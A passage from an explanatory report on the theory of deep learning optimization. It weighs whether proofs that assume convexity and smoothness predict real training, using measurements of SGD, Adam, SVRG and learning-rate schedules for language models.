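The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex, but the network's loss is not. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, calls deliberately introducing such distortions idealization, and Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that different types need different justifications. Galilean idealization makes a problem tractable, so it is natural to expect theorists to remove the false assumption when they can. Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that produce the effect, and is defended on the grounds that the omitted factors make no difference. Scientists may also use several incompatible models side by side, each for a different purpose. Convexity is usually a Galilean idealization, because theorists assume it to make the proof possible.

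The standard check is to remove the idealization and see whether the effect survives. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) illustrates this with Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity, and the new model refined the energy levels and accounted for the fine structure in hydrogen's spectrum. It also reduced to Bohr's model for slow electrons, so the main results had not depended on ignoring relativity.

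Weisberg reads this check as a demand to return eventually to a complete description of the system, which critics consider impossible. Luo and Chua reply that nobody needs a complete description. Sommerfeld's model still treated the proton as having no internal structure, but it showed that one falsehood was harmless within a certain range. Some philosophers doubt that idealizations can always be removed even in this limited way. Robert Batterman argues that certain explanations in physics need an infinite idealization. In the standard theory of boiling, for example, a truly sharp transition appears only with infinitely many particles, though any real liquid has a finite number. Luo and Chua think later work has largely answered this worry. One common answer is that large finite systems already behave almost as the limit predicts, but this has to be checked for systems of realistic size.

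We therefore can't tell from the loss of 3.013 whether assuming convexity is harmless. A theorist could try to prove the same rate under a weaker assumption, or check whether the inequalities in the proof hold during the actual training run. Deep learning is in one respect an easier case than physics, because the code completely specifies the network and the training procedure. Researchers can therefore often restore what a theorem left out, such as mini-batches, and repeat the experiment.

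### Standards from within the field

Yarin Gal complained in *The Science of Deep Learning* (2015) that the field had overlooked falsification, which Gal distinguished from finding that a method fails. Researchers had found that batch normalisation, a way of rescaling signals inside a network, fails in some architectures, but no hypothesis had predicted that it would work there, so there was nothing to revise. A decade later, Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, still describes most research as exploratory. Researchers start from a system that works and look for improvements, and seldom set out to confirm a prediction. Nguyen finds relatively few theories that extrapolate reliably to distant conditions.

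Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect a theory they call "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics. It should start from the training procedure itself, make quantitative claims that simple, repeatable measurements support, and cover training, internal representations and final weights in one account. It should also be intuitive and help practitioners, for instance by reducing the effort they spend on tuning. They want to be explicit about where the theory breaks down, and expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks.

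A formula fitted after the fact could satisfy this description of "predictive". Simon and colleagues set a harder test for theories of scaling laws, the empirical rules by which loss falls as a power of model size, data or compute. They regard predicting the exponents from first principles as decisive, and report that no theory can yet do so robustly in realistic settings. Worrall's view would support this test, because a theory that predicts an exponent has one fewer constant to fit to the data.

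Simon and colleagues also name an assumption behind much of the field, the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. A finer grid reduces the error but takes more computation. Likewise, finite width and depth, and perhaps finite learning rates, batches and datasets, should typically make performance worse while saving time, memory or data. They say a finite-size effect would falsify the hypothesis if it brought a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

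This condition is very hard to meet. For example, finite learning rates steer training towards regions where the loss has less curvature, which sometimes improves performance on new data. But taking infinitesimal steps and adding a penalty on curvature can closely reproduce full-batch training at a finite learning rate, so this benefit doesn't refute the hypothesis. To refute it, a critic would have to rule out every such substitute, including ones nobody has invented. At least until someone makes the hypothesis precise, it is more useful as a guide to research than as a claim to test.

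### The dispute over what the theory has achieved

The blogger who wrote *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* had reviewed the paper a few days earlier on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The reviewer found the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. Learning mechanics had mostly derived what experimenters had already observed. Its notable practical success was a set of rules for adjusting learning rates and other settings as networks grow, and the reviewer thought people could also have found these by experiment or from toy models.

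The reviewer made the partial retraction after talking with colleagues and rereading the literature. The reviewer had associated infinite-width theory with a limit in which a network's internal features stay fixed during training, unlike those of real networks. Mean-field theory, another approach, has a limit in which the features change. The reviewer had also credited the scaling rules to the genius of one researcher, Greg Yang, but learned that they grew out of earlier work at Google Brain on how signals pass through networks with random weights. The reviewer concluded that at least one tradition in the field had made cumulative progress and produced falsifiable predictions that practice confirmed, but still had doubts about any theory that would explain why SGD finds networks that generalize or which features those networks learn.

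No new experiment prompted the retraction, and the review had already acknowledged the main practical success. The case for the scaling rules is therefore no stronger than before when measured by a likelihood ratio or by severity. Lakatos's standard supports the retraction more, because he judged a series of theories together. A programme in which each theory builds on the last is more promising than one with a single isolated success.

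In *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, Hoogland (2023) argued that theorists compete over vacuous bounds that serve mainly as "political benchmarks" and offer little insight. Hoogland wanted them to explain observed phenomena instead, such as double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. In the comments, Ege Erdil wrote that informal explanations of known results are quite easy to produce, and asked that theorists also make concrete predictions about cases they had not seen. Another commenter applied the same standard to singular learning theory, Hoogland's preferred alternative, and thought it had not yet predicted non-trivial properties of real networks.

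Erdil's demand is better, since a theorist who explains double descent after seeing it has many chances to adjust the explanation. Nguyen argues that even loose bounds help explain why networks usually generalize better with more data. This defence works for bounds that shrink as data are added, but not for the bounds in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, which grew.

### The case for worst-case theorems

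Unlike an average-case fit, a worst-case theorem covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including untested ones. Suppose an engineer adds small random disturbances to an image 10,000 times and the network classifies it correctly every time. The engineer can be 95% confident that random disturbances of this kind cause an error less than about 0.03% of the time. But an attacker doesn't choose disturbances at random, and Nguyen notes that people can easily construct adversarial examples, which are images with imperceptible changes that make a network confidently wrong. A proof that no disturbance below a certain size changes the network's answer covers the ones an attacker would search for as well as random ones.

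Such proofs exist, but Nguyen reports that they are hard to scale to modern architectures or apply only where someone can state exactly what counts as correct. A theorem also guarantees nothing where its assumptions fail, as they do when the bound DG/√T is applied to a network. The choice between the two kinds of theory should depend on the use. An accurate prediction of the average is enough to decide how long to train a model, and a loose guarantee adds little, but that prediction can be nearly irrelevant when the aim is to rule out a rare, serious failure.

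### Five questions for the cases that follow

Most of the cases in the rest of this report are claims about typical behaviour, and five questions help to judge them. A formula meant only to forecast a loss needs good answers to the questions about prediction, constants and rivals. A theory meant to explain the loss also needs good answers to those about idealization and intervention.

1. Did anyone predict the result in advance? If not, did the result shape the theory? A known result can still count if nobody needed it to build the theory, but this is harder to verify than a dated prediction.
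2. How many constants did the researchers fit, and to how many results? Choosing among formulas counts as fitting too.
3. Did a rival predict the same? The result of 3.013 counts heavily against 1/T but barely separates an exponent of 0.5 from one of 0.6. Beating a rival that nobody believes is worth little.
4. Has anyone removed the idealization and checked the result again? A partial check is useful if it establishes the range in which the false assumption does no harm.
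5. Did intervening on the supposed cause work? Without such an experiment, for instance on the starting distance D, a good fit supports the shape of the curve but not the theory's explanation of it.

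## Does it matter if the assumptions of a proof are false?

The conclusion of a proof can still hold when an assumption is false, because the proof usually needs only one or two of the assumption's consequences. The textbook proof for SGD uses convexity first to compare the current loss with the loss at the solution, and then to replace the average of the losses by the loss at the averaged weights. If the loss is non-convex in a region that training never enters, the comparison with the solution can still hold at every training step.

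Tran and colleagues therefore measured the inequalities that proofs use, along the paths that optimizers take. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, as well as two language models, BERT and GPT-2. They trained each network once with AdamW and once with SGD with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one.

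### Measuring convexity along the path

Their simplest measure is the convexity gap. Take the current weights wₜ, some reference weights v, and the loss Lₜ on the current mini-batch, whose gradient at wₜ is gₜ. Then

gap = Lₜ(wₜ) − Lₜ(v) − ⟨gₜ, wₜ − v⟩

A convex loss lies on or above its tangents, so its gap is never positive. One positive gap therefore proves that the mini-batch loss isn't convex, while a long series of negative gaps shows only that the loss is consistent with convexity at the pairs of points checked.

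Tran and colleagues first used the previous step's weights as the reference, which tests convexity over very short distances. They averaged the gaps, because proofs also add up their inequalities over many steps. But a proof about reaching the solution has to compare the current weights with the solution, which may be far away. For this they defined the convexity ratio

K = Σ⟨∇L(wₜ), wₜ − w⋆⟩ / Σ[L(wₜ) − L(w⋆)]

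Nobody knows the true solution, so w⋆ here is the final weights of an earlier training run. If the loss is convex, K is at least 1.

| Training run in the study by Tran and colleagues | Average gap from the previous step | Convexity ratio K |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Negative, as for a convex loss | Above 1 with AdamW, above 0.5 with SGD |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Positive | Fails much as for GPT-2 |
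| BERT | Often changes sign | Between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2 | Negative, as for a convex loss | Negative |

A ratio between 0 and 1 weakens the textbook bound without destroying it. Most of the proof in the first section never mentions convexity. Expanding the squared distance and adding up the steps shows that, on average, the sum in the numerator of K is at most DG√T at the recommended learning rate. Dividing by K turns this into a limit on the excess loss:

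average excess loss over the run ≤ DG/(K√T)

If K is 0.5, the bound doubles. If K is 0.1, the bound is ten times as large, and guaranteeing the same loss takes 100 times as many steps. The bound now applies to the average loss during the run, not to the loss at the averaged weights, because a bound on that loss would again require convexity.

The bound keeps its shape if K stays roughly constant as runs get longer. D and G are unknown anyway, so a researcher who fits A/√T to real losses absorbs the factor 1/K into A without noticing. A false assumption can leave the functional form intact and make only an unmeasured constant wrong. If K shrank as T grew, the predicted shape would change too.

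No such repair works when K is negative. The numerator is then negative, so it is below DG√T however large the excess loss is. Dividing by K also reverses the inequality, so it shows only that the excess loss is at least some negative number.

GPT-2 is the odd case, since its loss looks convex from one step to the next but its ratio is negative. Gradient steps on average pointed away from the endpoint of the earlier run, even as the loss fell. This may partly reflect the choice of endpoint. A network has many equivalent solutions, because reordering its hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. The proof works if K is positive for at least one low-loss point, but Tran and colleagues evaluated only one such point.

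Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues got more encouraging results from related measurements in *No Wrong Turns*. They tracked the restricted secant inequality, which requires the gradient's component pointing away from the solution to be at least proportional to the distance from it, and the error bound, which limits the gradient's size to a multiple of that distance. Both stayed stable along training paths. The restricted secant inequality requires the inner product that was negative for GPT-2 to be positive, so the two studies support different conclusions, though both results depend on the reference point.

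The first version of Tran and colleagues' paper concluded that none of the assumptions it tested reliably captures performance. The later version, *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning*, concludes instead that the key inequalities of convex proofs often hold in practice even though the loss is not convex, while analyses based on smoothness fail in most scenarios.

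### Smoothness fares worse

For smoothness, Tran and colleagues measured how much the gradient on one mini-batch changes between successive weights, divided by the distance moved:

instantaneous smoothness = ‖gₜ(wₜ) − gₜ(wₜ₋₁)‖ / ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖

A smooth loss keeps this below a fixed limit β. The measured values did appear to have a limit, but in many runs it was between a thousand and a million. For plain gradient descent, the standard proof guarantees a falling loss only when the learning rate is below 2/β, so a limit of a million requires a learning rate below two millionths. Qi (2026) describes the same problem in *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality*. When the smoothness limit is very large, the learning rate derived from theory is near zero, which does not reflect how training behaves at realistic rates.

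*Nonconvex optimization*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that the standard proof requires smoothness only along the line from one set of weights to the next, not everywhere. But even this local smoothness isn't a fixed property of the network. In Tran and colleagues' runs, the local smoothness constant rose whenever the learning rate fell, so a practitioner who measured it and lowered the learning rate to suit would then find a higher value.

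Most proofs for smooth nonconvex losses show that each update goes downhill on average, and Tran and colleagues also tested this directly. After each update, they computed the gradient on a fresh mini-batch, to avoid bias, and took its inner product with the update. They call this the update correlation. A negative value means that the loss still slopes down in the direction of the update. The values were negative on average for simple convex problems but positive for nearly all the deep networks. The exception was GPT-2 trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and its values also became positive when they shuffled the data or switched to another collection.

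The loss can fall even when the product of an update and the slope at the new point is positive. For example, suppose the loss is βw²/2, the weight starts at w = 1, and the learning rate is 1.5/β. The update is −1.5, which moves the weight past the minimum to −0.5. The slope there is −0.5β, so its product with the update is +0.75β, but the loss has fallen by 75%. Morchdi, Zhou and colleagues found in *Exploring Gradient Oscillation in Deep Neural Network Training* that a significant part of progress in real networks happens this way, with gradients that largely reverse from one step to the next.

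Tran and colleagues say that every standard analysis they know of also predicts a negative correlation. This claim is too strong for gradient descent with exact gradients, since the standard proof covers the bowl above, where the learning rate is below 2/β. The measurements count more clearly against proofs that need small learning rates, including most proofs for noisy gradients.

One alternative avoids the smoothness assumption altogether. Suppose the optimizer multiplies each planned update Δ by a random number s, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Integration by parts then gives

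E[L(w + sΔ)] − L(w) = E⟨∇L(w + sΔ), Δ⟩

so the inner product equals the expected change in the loss exactly. Tran and colleagues added this random scaling to the training of GPT-2, and the running total of the inner products closely followed the change in the loss. This is hardly a severe test of a theory of networks, because the identity holds for almost any differentiable loss. Its value is that a proof can use it safely. The price is a change to the optimizer that practitioners do not normally make.

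### Repairing the assumption

Other theorists kept smoothness but weakened it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training*, let the limit on curvature grow with the gradient:

sharpness at w ≤ a + b‖∇L(w)‖

where a and b are constants. The loss eʷ shows what this gains. Its curvature grows without limit, so it is not smooth in the old sense, but its curvature always equals its slope, so it satisfies the new condition with a = 0 and b = 1.

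The weaker condition leads to a different learning rate, 1/(a + b‖∇L(w)‖), so each step moves the weights a distance of ‖∇L(w)‖/(a + b‖∇L(w)‖). If a is 1 and b is 10, a gradient of length 0.01 moves the weights about 0.009, nearly in proportion to the gradient, while a gradient of length 100 moves them only about 0.1. The distance never exceeds 1/b, however steep the loss. This closely resembles gradient clipping, the common practice of shortening any gradient above a chosen length. Practitioners were already clipping gradients, so by Lakatos's standard the condition explained a known success and did not predict a new one.

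Shulgin extends the condition by giving each layer its own a and b and its own way of measuring distance. When training NanoGPT, a small language model, the fitted condition closely matched the measured smoothness, while a constant limit could be substantially less accurate. The fitted values also varied strongly between layers within a run. For several layers a was close to zero, which makes the recommended move about 1/b regardless of gradient size. Muon and Scion also make moves of a set size in each layer.

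The fit is weak evidence, because a model with two adjustable constants per layer should follow a measured curve better than one with a single constant. The match with Scion's tuned learning rates, described in the first section, is better evidence because nobody fitted the constants to those rates. However, it doesn't show that the same constants would work for a new network.

Shulgin's claim about approximate updates is easier to test. Muon orthogonalizes a matrix at each step, meaning that it stretches all directions of the update equally. Earlier analyses assumed that it does this exactly, but the software uses an approximation that takes less compute. When Shulgin included the approximation, the theory implied that steps should be smaller when the orthogonalization is less precise. Experiments on NanoGPT that varied the precision confirmed the direction of this effect, but not its exact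 size.

An assumption may also be so general that it rules out very little. Qi replaces the quadratic functions in the definitions of convexity and smoothness with a much wider family. Many training losses then satisfy the smoothness condition within a bounded region if the constants are large enough. Qi acknowledges that one loss can fit many choices of function, and that poor choices give bounds too loose to guide practice.

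### When a false assumption hides a failure

Some false assumptions make a proof wrong about where training ends up, not just how fast it gets there. Differentially private training clips gradients and adds noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect the network. Shulgin notes that many proofs for such methods assume either bounded gradients or a clipping threshold so high that clipping has no effect.

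If a proof assumes that gradient clipping never acts, its guarantee can be false for the method people run, as an example adapted from Shulgin shows. Two computers hold the losses (w − 3)²/2 and (w + 3)²/2, whose average is lowest at w = 0. At w = 2 the gradients are −1 and 5. Their average is 2, so ordinary gradient descent moves towards 0. But if each computer clips its gradient to a length of at most 1, the gradients become −1 and 1, which cancel, and training stops at w = 2. A lower learning rate doesn't help. The proof would still guarantee convergence to 0.

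Shulgin finds a similar failure in independent subnetwork training, in which each computer trains only part of a network. Each computer takes its gradient on a different, smaller network, so training can settle away from the lowest loss of the full network, again whatever the learning rate. Theorists might miss this if they expect the method to behave like SGD with compressed gradients. These errors change where training settles, whereas a ratio K of 0.5 only makes training slower in the bound.

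### Faster rates without faster training

A theorem is a conditional statement, so a network that violates its assumptions doesn't refute it, but the theorem doesn't apply to that network either. A prediction based on the theorem has to be tested separately, and it may well succeed. Bu and colleagues, for example, predict losses in deep learning from a convex bound. A prediction can also fail even when the theorem is correct and its assumptions are reasonable.

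Variance reduction is a good example. SGD is slow to reach high precision because its gradients stay noisy even near the solution. The best-known remedy, stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG), stores a snapshot w̃ of the weights from time to time and computes the full gradient there. At each later step it uses

gₜ(wₜ) − gₜ(w̃) + ∇L(w̃)

in place of gₜ(wₜ). Both mini-batch gradients come from the same examples, so much of their noise cancels while wₜ is close to the snapshot. The result still equals the true gradient on average.

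The theoretical gain from variance reduction is large. Suppose the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive minimum, and let κ be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. To come within ε of the lowest loss, SGD needs on the order of κ/ε gradient computations, while variance reduction needs on the order of (n + κ) ln(1/ε), where n is the number of training examples. With n at 50,000, κ at 1,000 and ε at one millionth, SGD needs about a billion computations and variance reduction about 700,000, ignoring constants. Theorists later proved faster rates for smooth nonconvex losses too, so convexity alone doesn't explain what followed.

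Defazio and Bottou (2019), in *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*, found that SVRG did not improve the training of modern image classifiers, even after they dealt with some practical obstacles. For instance, training software usually crops and flips images at random, so an example is different when the optimizer returns to it, and the noise no longer cancels. Defazio and Bottou fixed this by reusing the same random changes at the snapshot.

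They then measured the variance of the gradients, which SVRG is supposed to reduce. If the mini-batch gradients at the current weights and at the snapshot are equally noisy and have correlation ρ, the variance of the SVRG gradient is 2(1 − ρ) times that of SGD, so SVRG increases the variance when ρ is below 1/2. SVRG also needs about three gradient computations per example if it takes one snapshot per pass through the data. With the same computation, SGD could triple its mini-batch and cut its variance to a third, so SVRG has the lower variance only if ρ exceeds 5/6. In the larger networks, the weights moved away from the snapshot so quickly that the benefit often disappeared early in each pass, and for much of training the SVRG gradients were noisier than ordinary ones.

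This is more informative than a poor final loss because it shows that the mechanism is what failed. The theorem is still true, but it covers learning rates small enough to keep the weights near the snapshot, and practitioners use larger ones.

The measurement also suggests scaling down the correction. Multiplying it by a coefficient c makes the variance 1 − 2cρ + c² times that of SGD. The best choice is c = ρ, which never increases the variance but reduces it by only a quarter when ρ is 0.5. In *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that deeper networks need a weaker correction that shrinks during training, and that using it lowers the training loss. So the failure was specific to the full-strength correction that the classical theory recommends.

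Momentum has the opposite problem, since it often speeds up training in practice but looks worse in theory. In *Understanding Polyak's Momentum in Deep Learning May Require Rethinking Non-Convex Optimization*, Kim and Yun measured progress by the average size of the gradient over a run, as is usual for nonconvex problems. They proved that the worst case with momentum can be worse than the guaranteed result without it, even when each method uses its best constant learning rate. A designer who relied on this comparison would sometimes drop momentum. The comparison holds for the hardest losses in the class, but the losses of the networks people train are evidently not among them.

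### The error in Adam's proof

Adam divides each weight's update by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. The constant β₂ sets how slowly old gradients fade from this average, and β₁ does the same for a running average of the gradients themselves. Adam's original convergence proof relied on the effective learning rate η/√v never increasing. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) pointed out that it can increase, because v shrinks as a large gradient fades from the average.

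"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" gives a counterexample with one weight between −1 and 1. The slope of the loss is C at every third step and −1 at the other two, with C above 2. If C = 10, the slopes add up to 8 every three steps, so the weight should fall to −1. The example sets β₁ to 0 and, for this C, β₂ to 1/101. At the large slope, Adam divides by about 10 and moves the weight by −1.00η, where η is the learning rate. Most of that slope's influence is gone by the next two steps, which move the weight by +0.71η and +1.00η. The weight therefore rises by about 0.70η every three steps, ignoring any decay in η, and ends at 1, the worst possible point.

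Their corrected algorithm, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example, the three moves become −1.00η, +0.10η and +0.10η, so the weight moves in the right direction overall. Reddi and colleagues reported better results than Adam on a few small problems. But Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, compared fifteen optimizers, including AMSGrad, in more than 50,000 training runs and found that none of the newer methods consistently beat Adam.

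The counterexample is correct, and Reddi and colleagues proved more generally that, for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ below √β₂, Adam fails to converge to the optimum on some convex problem. The usual defaults, 0.9 and 0.999, satisfy this condition, so it may seem strange that Adam works in practice.

*Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification on Update Rules* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains this by the order in which the constants and the problem are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ and then look for a problem on which Adam fails, whereas practitioners start with a problem and can adjust the constants to it. In the example with C = 10, raising β₂ to 0.999 keeps v near 34, and the weight then moves in the right direction, by about −1.4η every three steps. With the same β₂, the weight moves the wrong way again if the slope is 20,000 once every 10,000 steps and −1 otherwise,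 but someone training on that problem could choose a different β₂.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that, for a given problem, Adam approaches a region where the gradient is small if β₂ is large enough and β₁ is below √β₂. Noisier gradients make the region larger. The theorem does not explain why Adam often beats SGD, an advantage sometimes attributed to gradient noise. The required β₂ also depends on the problem, so the theorem does not guarantee that 0.999 is large enough for a particular language model. They also proved that a small β₂ can make Adam diverge on a fixed problem, and they advise raising β₂ first when training with Adam goes badly. That advice is easy to test by changing one number and rerunning the training.

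## Why does a convex bound predict language-model loss curves?

A bound closely related to the textbook one for SGD reproduces the shape of language-model loss curves, and researchers have used it to choose better learning rates. This is surprising because the textbook bound assumes a convex loss and covers only averaged weights, and a key inequality in its proof had the wrong sign when Tran and colleagues measured it for GPT-2.

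### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

A learning-rate schedule combines a peak rate γ with a shape sₜ between 0 and 1, so that the learning rate at step t is ηₜ = γsₜ. Most schedules begin with a warmup, a short phase in which the rate rises from near zero. The cosine schedule then lowers the rate along half a cosine wave:

sₜ = ½[1 + cos(πt/T)]

The rate falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. Because the formula contains T, the length of the run affects the rate almost from the start. If someone decides halfway through to train for twice as long, the rates already used were wrong for the longer run.

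The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) avoids this. It keeps the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it to zero in a final cooldown, for example over the last 20% of steps. To extend a run, training resumes at the peak rate from the weights just before the cooldown. The loss falls slowly during the stable phase and drops suddenly once the cooldown begins. In 2024, Hägele and colleagues found that WSD ends at about the same loss as cosine when training language models. A theory of schedules should explain both the sudden drop and why the two schedules reach similar final losses.

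### A bound for the final weights

Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, derived a bound on the final loss for any schedule, and Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, give a short proof. Write Sₖ for the sum of the learning rates from step k to the last step T, and Vₖ for the sum of their squares. If the loss is convex and G caps the gradients, then

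E[L(w_T)] − L⋆ ≤ D²/(2S₁) + G²V₁/(2S₁) + (G²/2) Σₖ (ηₖ/Sₖ₊₁)(Vₖ/Sₖ)

where k runs from 1 to T − 1. The first term is the cost of starting at a distance D from the solution, and it shrinks as the learning rates add up. The second is a penalty for taking large steps. At a constant rate, these two terms are the textbook bound, D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2, which limits the average loss over the run.

The third term covers the gap between that average and the final loss. The proof removes steps from the average one at a time, starting with the earliest, until only the final loss remains. Removing step k raises the average if the loss at step k was lower than the average from step k on. To bound this increase, the proof repeats the textbook argument from step k on, with wₖ in place of the solution. The starting distance is then zero, so the average from step k on exceeds the loss at step k by at most G²Vₖ/(2Sₖ).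 Multiplying this bound by ηₖ/Sₖ₊₁, the ratio of step k's weight to the total weight of the remaining steps, and summing over k gives the third term.

At a constant rate η, the ratio Vₖ/Sₖ is η and the ratio ηₖ/Sₖ₊₁ is 1/(T − k), so the third term is

(ηG²/2)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1)) ≈ (ηG²/2) ln T

The last steps contribute most to the sum because few steps remain after them to correct any harm they cause. In a run of 10,000 steps, the final 100 account for more than half of the sum.

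Now suppose the rate falls linearly from γ to zero, and consider a step with m steps still to go. Its rate is about γm/T, and the later rates average half of that, so ηₖ/Sₖ₊₁ is about 2/m. Vₖ/Sₖ is about 2γm/(3T). Multiplying the two ratios cancels m and leaves about 4γ/(3T) for every step, so the sum over T steps is about 4γ/3. The logarithm disappears because the size of each step is proportional to the number of steps left to correct it.

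Formulas that Schaipp and colleagues and Bu and colleagues derived from the bound give these values for 10,000 steps:

| Schedule, without warmup | Bound at the best peak rate, in units of DG/√T | Best peak rate, in units of D/(G√T) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.28 | 0.30 |
| WSD with 20% cooldown | 2.16 | 0.51 |
| Cosine | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| Linear decay | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Cosine and WSD differ by only about 5%, which fits the tie seen in practice.

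These numbers are loose even for convex losses. For linear decay, a separate argument by Defazio and colleagues gives DG/√T, which is half the value in the table and the best possible guarantee. But a better proof could not remove the logarithm, because Kornowski and Shamir (2026) proved in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal* that no schedule chosen without knowing T can guarantee a rate better than √(ln T/T) for the final weights.

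Grimmer and Shen (2026), in *Exact Theory and Optimal Stepsizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the exact worst case for smooth convex losses with noisy gradients and showed that the best learning rates decrease throughout the run. Condat and Richtárik (2026), in *Exact Last-Iterate Bounds and Optimal Stepsizes for Proximal Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the result to losses with an added non-smooth part. In that setting too, a constant learning rate weakens the guarantee by a logarithmic factor, while linear decay matches the best possible guarantee for long runs.

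The ranking also holds for neural networks. Defazio and colleagues compared linear decay with older schedules on ten deep learning problems, and linear decay matched or outperformed the others on all ten. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 4.35% with linear decay, 6.37% with a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, and 8.04% with a constant rate.

### The bound beside real loss curves

Schaipp and colleagues set D and G to 1, chose the peak rate that minimizes the bound for each run length, and plotted the bound at every step. They compared it with the loss curves from Hägele and colleagues, who had trained a Llama-style model with 210 million parameters using AdamW. The shapes match closely, including the sudden drop during the cooldown. For WSD with 10,000 steps, the bound falls from about 0.050 at step 4,000 to 0.039 at step 8,000, where the cooldown starts, and then to 0.022 over the last 2,000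 steps.

The bound also gives a best peak learning rate that is proportional to 1/√T and about twice as large for cosine as for WSD. The real runs used peak rates of 0.001 for cosine and 0.0005 for WSD. The factor of two makes sense because WSD's learning rate averages 90% of its peak, while cosine's averages 50%.

The curves were already known, so the theory did not predict a new result. But the theorem dates from 2023, before Hägele and colleagues published their curves, and nobody fitted D or G to them, so the match counts in the theory's favour by Worrall's standard. The match is less exact than it sounds, because comparing the two plots by eye means stretching and shifting one to fit the other, which amounts to fitting two constants.

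The match also depended on which theorem Schaipp and colleagues chose. It disappeared when they replaced the bound with a standard one on the lowest loss so far. They had a good independent reason to prefer the bound on the final weights, since practitioners keep those weights.

A second check assumed that the cap on the gradients shrinks during training, as 1/√t or 1/t. The bound then no longer clearly shows the drop, and WSD gets a much better bound than cosine, contrary to experience. A roughly constant cap is realistic for at least some language models. *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) reports that the size of the gradient changed by only 25% after warmup in a run with AdamW and linear decay.

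Convex losses can themselves drop suddenly during the cooldown, so the drop in the upper bound doesn't come only from the proof becoming tighter there. Schaipp and colleagues tested this by using Drori and Teboulle's method to search by computer for the convex loss functions on which gradient descent does worst. In runs of 60 steps, the worst-case loss they found also drops during the cooldown. The actual loss on a convex problem with two weights does too, which shows that the drop can occur without a network or a non-convex loss.

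### Using the bound to tune training

Schaipp and colleagues then tested the bound more strongly by using it to choose learning rates for new runs. If someone has tuned WSD for 50,000 steps and wants to continue to 100,000 or 200,000, the bound implies that they should cut the rate to 52.5% of its old value for the first extension and to 37.5% for the second. Scaling by 1/√T alone would give 71% and 50%, but the early steps have already used a rate too high for the longer run, and a deeper cut compensates for this.

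In models with 124 and 210 million parameters, cutting the learning rate at step 40,000 lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving it unchanged. The researchers estimated that the unchanged schedule would need about 6% more steps to reach the same loss in the shorter extension and 7% more in the longer one. As predicted, the loss dropped just after the cut, but it then fell more slowly than the bound implied.

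A second experiment changed the schedule and kept the run length fixed. The bound implies that switching from WSD with a 20% cooldown to linear decay should double the best peak learning rate. For the 124-million-parameter model, the measured ratio was almost exactly two. Linear decay reached a loss of 2.9535, against 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown. However, the measured ratio partly depends on the theory, because the researchers estimated the best rate for each cooldown length by fitting A/γ + Bγ + C, a formula suggested by the bound, to runs at only four rates. With three free constants, this formula will fit almost any four points closely.

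The theorem covers SGD, but the language models were trained with AdamW. Schaipp and colleagues acknowledge this gap and repeated some of the comparisons on an image classifier trained with SGD plus momentum, where they again found the factor of two between cosine and WSD. Another theorem by Defazio and colleagues covers any optimizer with a guarantee on its average performance over a run. It shows that adding a schedule turns this into a guarantee for the final weights. The loss must still be convex, and Reddi and colleagues found an error in Adam's original guarantee of average performance.

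### Fitting the constants

Bu and colleagues instead replace D, G and L⋆ in the same bound with fitted constants, and explicitly give up the original meanings of the three quantities. A fitted D no longer has to equal the distance to any solution, so they can apply the formula to optimizers that the theorem does not cover.

They first fitted the constants to half of a training run and predicted the loss in the other half from the learning rates. The predictions had an R² of at least 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit) for an image classifier and for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, each trained with two optimizers. The most informative case is a cyclic schedule, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. The measured loss rose and fell with the rate, as the formula predicts, whereas extending a smooth curve would have missed this.

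If the schedule decays suitably and the peak rate is proportional to 1/√T, the formula simplifies, and the final loss should be L∞ + Q/√T, where L∞ and Q are fitted constants. Bu and colleagues tested this in 240 GPT-2 training runs of 100 to 500,000 steps. For runs longer than about 2,500 steps, the final losses lay on a straight line when plotted against 1/√T, and the line extrapolated to runs about 80 times longer.

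They also found the best scaled learning rate for a model with 0.1 billion parameters and reused it for models with up to 7 billion, 70 times as many. The larger models followed the same form of curve. This is weaker evidence for the convex theorem, because the theorem has no term for model size. Infinite-width theory addresses how the best learning rate changes with a network's width.

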